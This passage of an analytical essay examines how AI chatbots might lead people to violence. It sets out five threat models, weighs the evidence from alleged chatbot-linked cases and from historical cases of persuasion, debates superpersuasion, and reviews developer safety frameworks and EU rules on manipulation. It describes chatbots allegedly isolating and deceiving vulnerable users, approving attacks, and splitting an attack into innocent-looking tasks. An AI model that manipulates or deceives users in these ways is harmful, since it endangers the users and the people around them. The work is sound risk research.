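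The null results are not reassuring either. Most conversations lasted less than ten minutes, whereas Gavalas used Gemini for weeks. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship, romance or mental health, the settings of most of the lawsuits. Researchers also cannot ethically assign someone who is already paranoid or suicidal to a chatbot that encourages him.

Even a large experiment could miss a rare effect. About 6,800 people talked to Gemini in Google DeepMind's studies. If a study of that size could test for violence and no one became violent, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,300 by the usual statistical rule.

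## What the record implies for threat models of AI-induced violence

Hinton did not say how a machine's talk would get people to kill. It could happen in at least five ways, and some have much better precedents than others:

1. *Compulsion.* An AI starts talking to a stranger who has no wish to hurt anyone. It finds the right words, and within minutes or hours he attacks somebody against his own will.
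2. *Relationship.* An AI talks to someone every day for weeks or months until he trusts it more than anybody else and has drifted away from his family and friends. It then proposes or approves an attack, and nobody is left to argue with him.
3. *Deception.* An AI gives someone a false belief about what an act is or what it will do. He carries out the act, which he would have refused if he had known the truth.
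4. *Borrowed authority.* An AI poses as an employer, a police officer or an official, or really does pass on orders for one. It gives instructions in small steps, and people obey because they trust the institution.
5. *Scale.* An AI talks to so many people that some of them are already close to violence. Its replies tip a few of these people into acting and have no such effect on anyone else.

A single case can involve several of these. If his father's account is right, Gavalas had an intense relationship with Gemini and also believed falsehoods about what was in the truck.

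### Compelling a stranger

No known case supports compulsion, the threat people usually imagine. Blanche Wittman would not "poison" Mr G. until she had a grievance, Delboeuf's J. would not fire at robbers she couldn't see, and the CIA has no known success with a hypnotised assassin. The argument from rarity is strongest here, because many criminals would have used such a power over strangers if it existed.

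The closest thing to a precedent is a set of laboratory experiments in which people threw "acid" or gave apparently dangerous shocks when a man they had just met told them to. But their trust in the experiment probably influenced them more than his words did.

Experiments on today's models also offer little support for compulsion. But all the evidence comes from human speakers and existing models, so it will not reassure anyone who expects AI to become far more persuasive than either.

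### Building a long, exclusive relationship

The relationship model has better precedents. Hardrup and Nielsen, the Heidelberg woman and her healer, and Roy and Carter all had long, intense relationships. In each case, one person's words were blamed for the harm, either by the other person or by a court.

It is much less clear what the words added, since Hardrup was already familiar with guns and Roy had already attempted suicide. A close companion seems to have a lot of influence over someone who is frightened or undecided, but much less over what that person wants in the first place.

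A chatbot can tell a user to avoid his father, but unlike Hearst's captors, it cannot lock the user up or stop his father from visiting.

Somebody could also build such a relationship on purpose. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) discusses a warning by Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, that terrorists could create chatbots to recruit people. Hall tested a Character.AI bot that played a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. Its creator had apparently made it as a joke or a provocation. The test shows that such a bot is easy to make, but not that it would succeed in recruiting anyone, including a more vulnerable user such as a lonely teenager.

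In December 2025 Allen still counted Chail as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise himself towards political violence, though a French case then in the courts appeared similar. Even Chail's case is a weak example, since he ordered his crossbow before he started talking to Sarai, his chatbot. Allen also lists attacks and plots in Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States in which the attackers had used AI for planning. These cases raise a different worry, that chatbots give practical help to people who have usually already decided to act.

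Allen also points out that a recruit has to find the chatbot himself and keep coming back to it. This limit would matter less if chatbots could seek people out.

### Misleading someone about the act

Hypnotists had little success in getting people to commit crimes by describing a false situation, and Orne doubted that their subjects were ever fully deceived. Ordinary lies work better. In 2017 two women poisoned Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were in a prank for a television show, and that the men who hired them had paid them for harmless pranks earlier. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and accepted a lesser plea from the other, so no verdict settled what they had believed. If the women told the truth, the men got two people to kill without changing their attitude to killing.

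Chatbots have already put someone in danger by deceiving strangers. Allen describes a man in Plymouth, Massachusetts, who used a woman's personal details to create three sexually explicit chatbots that impersonated her and told strangers who she was and where to find her. A stranger who turned up could have believed that she had invited him. But the man planned the deception and used the chatbots to carry it out.

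Someone tricked into violence has to believe the lie until the act is done. Gavalas went home when no truck came, and a person who is told that a gun is a toy may notice its weight. Deception is easier when the person never sees the harm, for example because they only deliver a parcel or change a setting. Milgram's teachers were most obedient when they read out the questions and somebody else gave the shocks. An AI that divided an attack into innocent-looking jobs for different people would not need to persuade any of them to be violent, so even if words cannot overcome a person's conscience, that would not prevent the attack.

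### Borrowing an institution's authority

The telephone hoaxes are the strongest precedent for any of the five models, and a machine could make such calls more cheaply. Suppose one manager in a hundred obeys. A man making 20 calls a day would succeed about once every five days, while software making 10,000 calls a day would succeed about a hundred times a day. But the software would also attract attention much sooner, and most restaurants would have heard about the calls after the first day.

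The call to Mount Washington ended in a sexual assault, but getting a manager to kill someone would be much harder. The cook and the maintenance man both refused to go along with far less.

A simple check, such as the call Summers eventually made to her own manager, can expose an impostor. The check fails if an employer or an army really has put an AI in charge of passing on orders, because headquarters would confirm them. People would then be obeying the institution, as they did long before AI, and the new danger would be that no person in it had decided to give the order.

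### Reaching the few who are already close

The scale model does not require an AI to be unusually persuasive. A simple formula gives the number of extra violent acts to expect in a year:

*extra acts = users × share of users close to acting × added probability that one of them acts*

Nobody has measured the second or third quantity, so every value in this table is an illustration.

| Users | Share close to acting | Added probability | Extra acts a year |
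|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | −0.1% | −10 |

In the first row, 10,000 users are close to violence and the chatbot leads one in a thousand of them to commit it, which gives ten acts a year. Raising both guesses tenfold gives a thousand acts a year, and dividing both by ten gives one act every ten years. Any single confident figure therefore mostly reflects the guesses behind it.

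The last row is there because a chatbot can also calm people down, as Sarai's earlier messages seem to have done for Chail in the castle grounds. The added probability is an average over everyone close to acting, including people the chatbot talks out of it. The public record will always make this average look worse than it is, because it includes families' lawsuits over deaths but no lawsuits over killings that a chatbot prevented.

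The share of people close to acting may be higher among heavy users than among the public, since lonely and paranoid people have more reason to spend hours talking to a chatbot. The added probability can also change suddenly. A company's update reaches all of its chatbot's users at about the same time, so one mistake in training could affect all 10,000 people in the first row.

### The killings to expect anyway

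If five in every 100,000 people killed somebody each year, which is close to the world's homicide rate, a billion chatbot users would commit about 100,000 killings in two years even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. At one in 100,000, a rate more typical of western Europe, they would commit about 20,000. Tom's Guide counted ten alleged chatbot homicides in just under two years, a tiny fraction of either number.

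All of these imagined killers use chatbots, so each has a chat history. If just one in a thousand had told a chatbot how much he hated his victim, 50 killings a year would be preceded by an alarming conversation. A lawyer could present each conversation to a jury, even though we have assumed that the chatbot did nothing to cause any of the killings.

But the low count doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Even several hundred extra killings among 100,000 wouldn't be noticeable in crime statistics, because the number of homicides changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The police may also never look at a killer's chats. The number of killings that chatbots caused could be higher or lower than the number of allegations.

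Crime statistics can at least rule out very large effects. Google DeepMind's experiments were too small to exclude a rate of one user in 2,300 killing somebody each year because of a chatbot. At that rate, a billion users would commit about 435,000 extra killings a year, nearly nine times the assumed background, and such an increase would be hard to miss.

A company could measure smaller effects by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users. To have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in a rate of five in 100,000, it would need to follow about 33 million people in each half for a year. The largest companies have enough users, but they would have to match accounts to criminal records, which would be a serious invasion of privacy. For now the best evidence comes from the details of individual cases, such as the date Chail bought his crossbow.

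### Does AI break the historical pattern?

For more than a century, words alone have rarely if ever made an unwilling person violent. They have worked mainly on people who half wanted to act, who believed a lie or who trusted the speaker's authority. There are reasons to think AI could cause more harm.

A chatbot is always available, whereas Nielsen needed a shared prison cell to talk to Hardrup every night, and Carter had to sleep and go to school. A chatbot with a memory can also return to something a user confessed months ago. It can adapt to each user, though it is unclear how much this helps it persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues contrast two studies on this question. Matz and colleagues found that messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little.

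AI can also make many attempts at once, and models keep improving. The rarity of cases is good evidence about hypnosis because hypnotists had a hundred years to be caught. Companion chatbots that remember their users have existed for only a few years, so a short list of cases is weaker evidence of what future versions could do.

However, AI has usually had weak effects in experiments when acting required some sacrifice. Other people also take away weapons, ask questions and call the police, and a would-be attacker usually has to get past several of them. This protection is weaker when a chatbot has told the would-be attacker that his father is a foreign agent.

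Companies train their models to refuse, a safeguard that was not available against Nielsen. Kowal and colleagues found that the results are uneven. Refusal training also does little good once people have a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that people with the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards.

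Finally, AI companies have logs of conversations. Nobody recorded what Nielsen said in cell 303, but OpenAI had flagged the British Columbia killer's account, and Google's systems had allegedly flagged Gavalas's messages. Logs could make AI easier to control than any human manipulator if somebody acts on them. However, companies don't have logs for a model that runs on the user's own computer.

On balance, AI seems to have increased the number and length of conversations much more than it has changed what a conversation can do to an ordinary person. That makes the relationship and scale threat models more worrying than they would be with a human speaker, but compulsion remains about as unlikely as before.

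### The dispute over superpersuasion

*Superpersuasion* is the ability to persuade people much better than the best human persuaders can. The modest form means winning over more people on average, and AI may already be on its way there. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. Compulsion would be possible only with the extreme form, which means finding words that would get almost anybody to do almost anything.

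People do sometimes kill because of what others have told them, and believers in the extreme form can argue that a system that understood how this happens might cause it on purpose. But recruits to armies and terrorist groups are also influenced by comrades, pay, training and sometimes threats, and most people who hear the same speeches never join.

A more technical argument is that some sequence of words might fool a person as completely as tiny changes to a picture can fool image-recognition software. However, researchers usually find these changes by inspecting the software's internal workings or by trying repeatedly on an identical copy. An AI that is only talking to someone can't see inside his brain, and he will remember its failed attempts and may walk away.

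A better argument is that an AI system could learn to manipulate people by trial and error, which doesn't require a deep understanding of the mind. Milgram adjusted his procedure until most people obeyed, and the restaurant caller had ten years of practice. An AI company has millions of conversations to learn from. But a system learns only from results it can observe, and violence is too rare to teach it much. In the first row of the table, a billion users commit only ten extra acts a year. A system could instead learn to make people dependent on it or get them to do small favours, but nobody knows how well those skills would transfer to getting people to commit violence.

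Sceptics also note that human persuaders usually have something to offer, such as money, sex, status or a job. A chatbot can offer company and advice, which are worth a lot to a lonely person but little to most others. This objection will weaken if AI systems control money. An AI that could pay a contract killer like James Perry would be a serious danger even without superpersuasion, though the violence would no longer be caused by words alone.

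Both sides could commit to predictions and so avoid the mistake that Wells and Erickson made. A believer could predict that, as models improve, more of the people who talk to them will give up something they badly want to keep. A sceptic could say in advance how large an increase would change his mind. So far, better models have produced larger changes in opinion without a clear rise in actions that require sacrifice. The extreme form therefore looks unlikely, but no experiment has tested a machine as capable as the one believers have in mind.

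### How developers treat the risk

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", beyond which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) already included harmful manipulation as a risk area. Under version 3.1 of the framework, from 17 April 2026, a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. A footnote counts only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, which amounts to the added-influence test.

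Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. It recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm fairly slowly and society can defend itself.

The threshold belongs to the framework's section on misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also puts manipulation there. That category fits a terrorist's recruiting bot or an automated police hoax, but not the Gavalas allegations, because nobody was using Gemini against him. A chatbot that led ten people to kill but had no effect on a billion others would not meet the threshold either, because it would not be changing behaviour "systematically". Version 3.1 added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which might fit such a chatbot, but so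 far the tier covers only weapons such as biological ones and the risks of AI research and loss of control. Google says that its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

OpenAI, by contrast, no longer tracks persuasion as a major risk. Its first framework did, and its recent models had reached "medium" on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three other areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company will handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

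The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to count under the new framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Only the most alarming row of the table comes close to that threshold, so leaving out chatbot violence is consistent with OpenAI's own criteria, whether or not those criteria are the right ones.

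In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks OpenAI was still researching. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The critics have the stronger argument in one respect. A company that stops measuring how persuasive its models are will find it harder to notice a sudden increase, and neither campaign limits nor misuse investigations would help a paranoid user whose chatbot agrees with him. The Model Spec could help him if the models follow it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, which would be a chance to resume the measurements.

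Other companies do test for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

### How the EU treats the risk

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour by using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Unlike the developers' thresholds, the ban can apply when a single person is harmed, and that person need not be the one the system influenced. Akbulut and colleagues note that it applies only if the system causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

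For manipulative techniques, the person must also have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. A court applying Article 5 to a killing would therefore face the same question as the courts in the Bompard and Hardrup cases, whether the person would have killed anyway, but it would have a transcript to help answer it. The company could argue that a chatbot that flatters everyone is not "purposefully" manipulative, but that argument would be weaker than it sounds because the Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their aim.

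The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A developer's framework hosted by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, uses the same four. On manipulation, the Code focuses mainly on large populations or important decision-makers, so one user's delusion would be a marginal case.

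The table compares the rules that do cover manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers none of the five models.

| Threat model | Google DeepMind's threshold | Article 5 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Yes, for deliberate misuse on a severe scale | Yes | If it threatens many people or key decision-makers |
| Relationship | Deliberate recruitment, but not accidents | Yes, if the chatbot manipulates or exploits a vulnerability | Only if widespread |
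| Deception | Yes, for deliberate misuse on a severe scale | Yes | Only if widespread or aimed at key decision-makers |
| Borrowed authority | Impostors, but not genuine orders | Impostors, but probably not genuine orders | Impostors, if widespread |
| Scale | Only if the effects are systematic and severe | Case by case | Yes, though it may miss very rare effects |

None of these rules would do much to stop a terrorist who runs his own chatbot, because he will not publish a safety framework or be deterred by a fine. Hall has suggested that Britain create a new criminal offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. The offence could apply to the maker of a recruiting bot, but it would not have applied to Sarai, because Replika's maker had designed the chatbot to be a friend.
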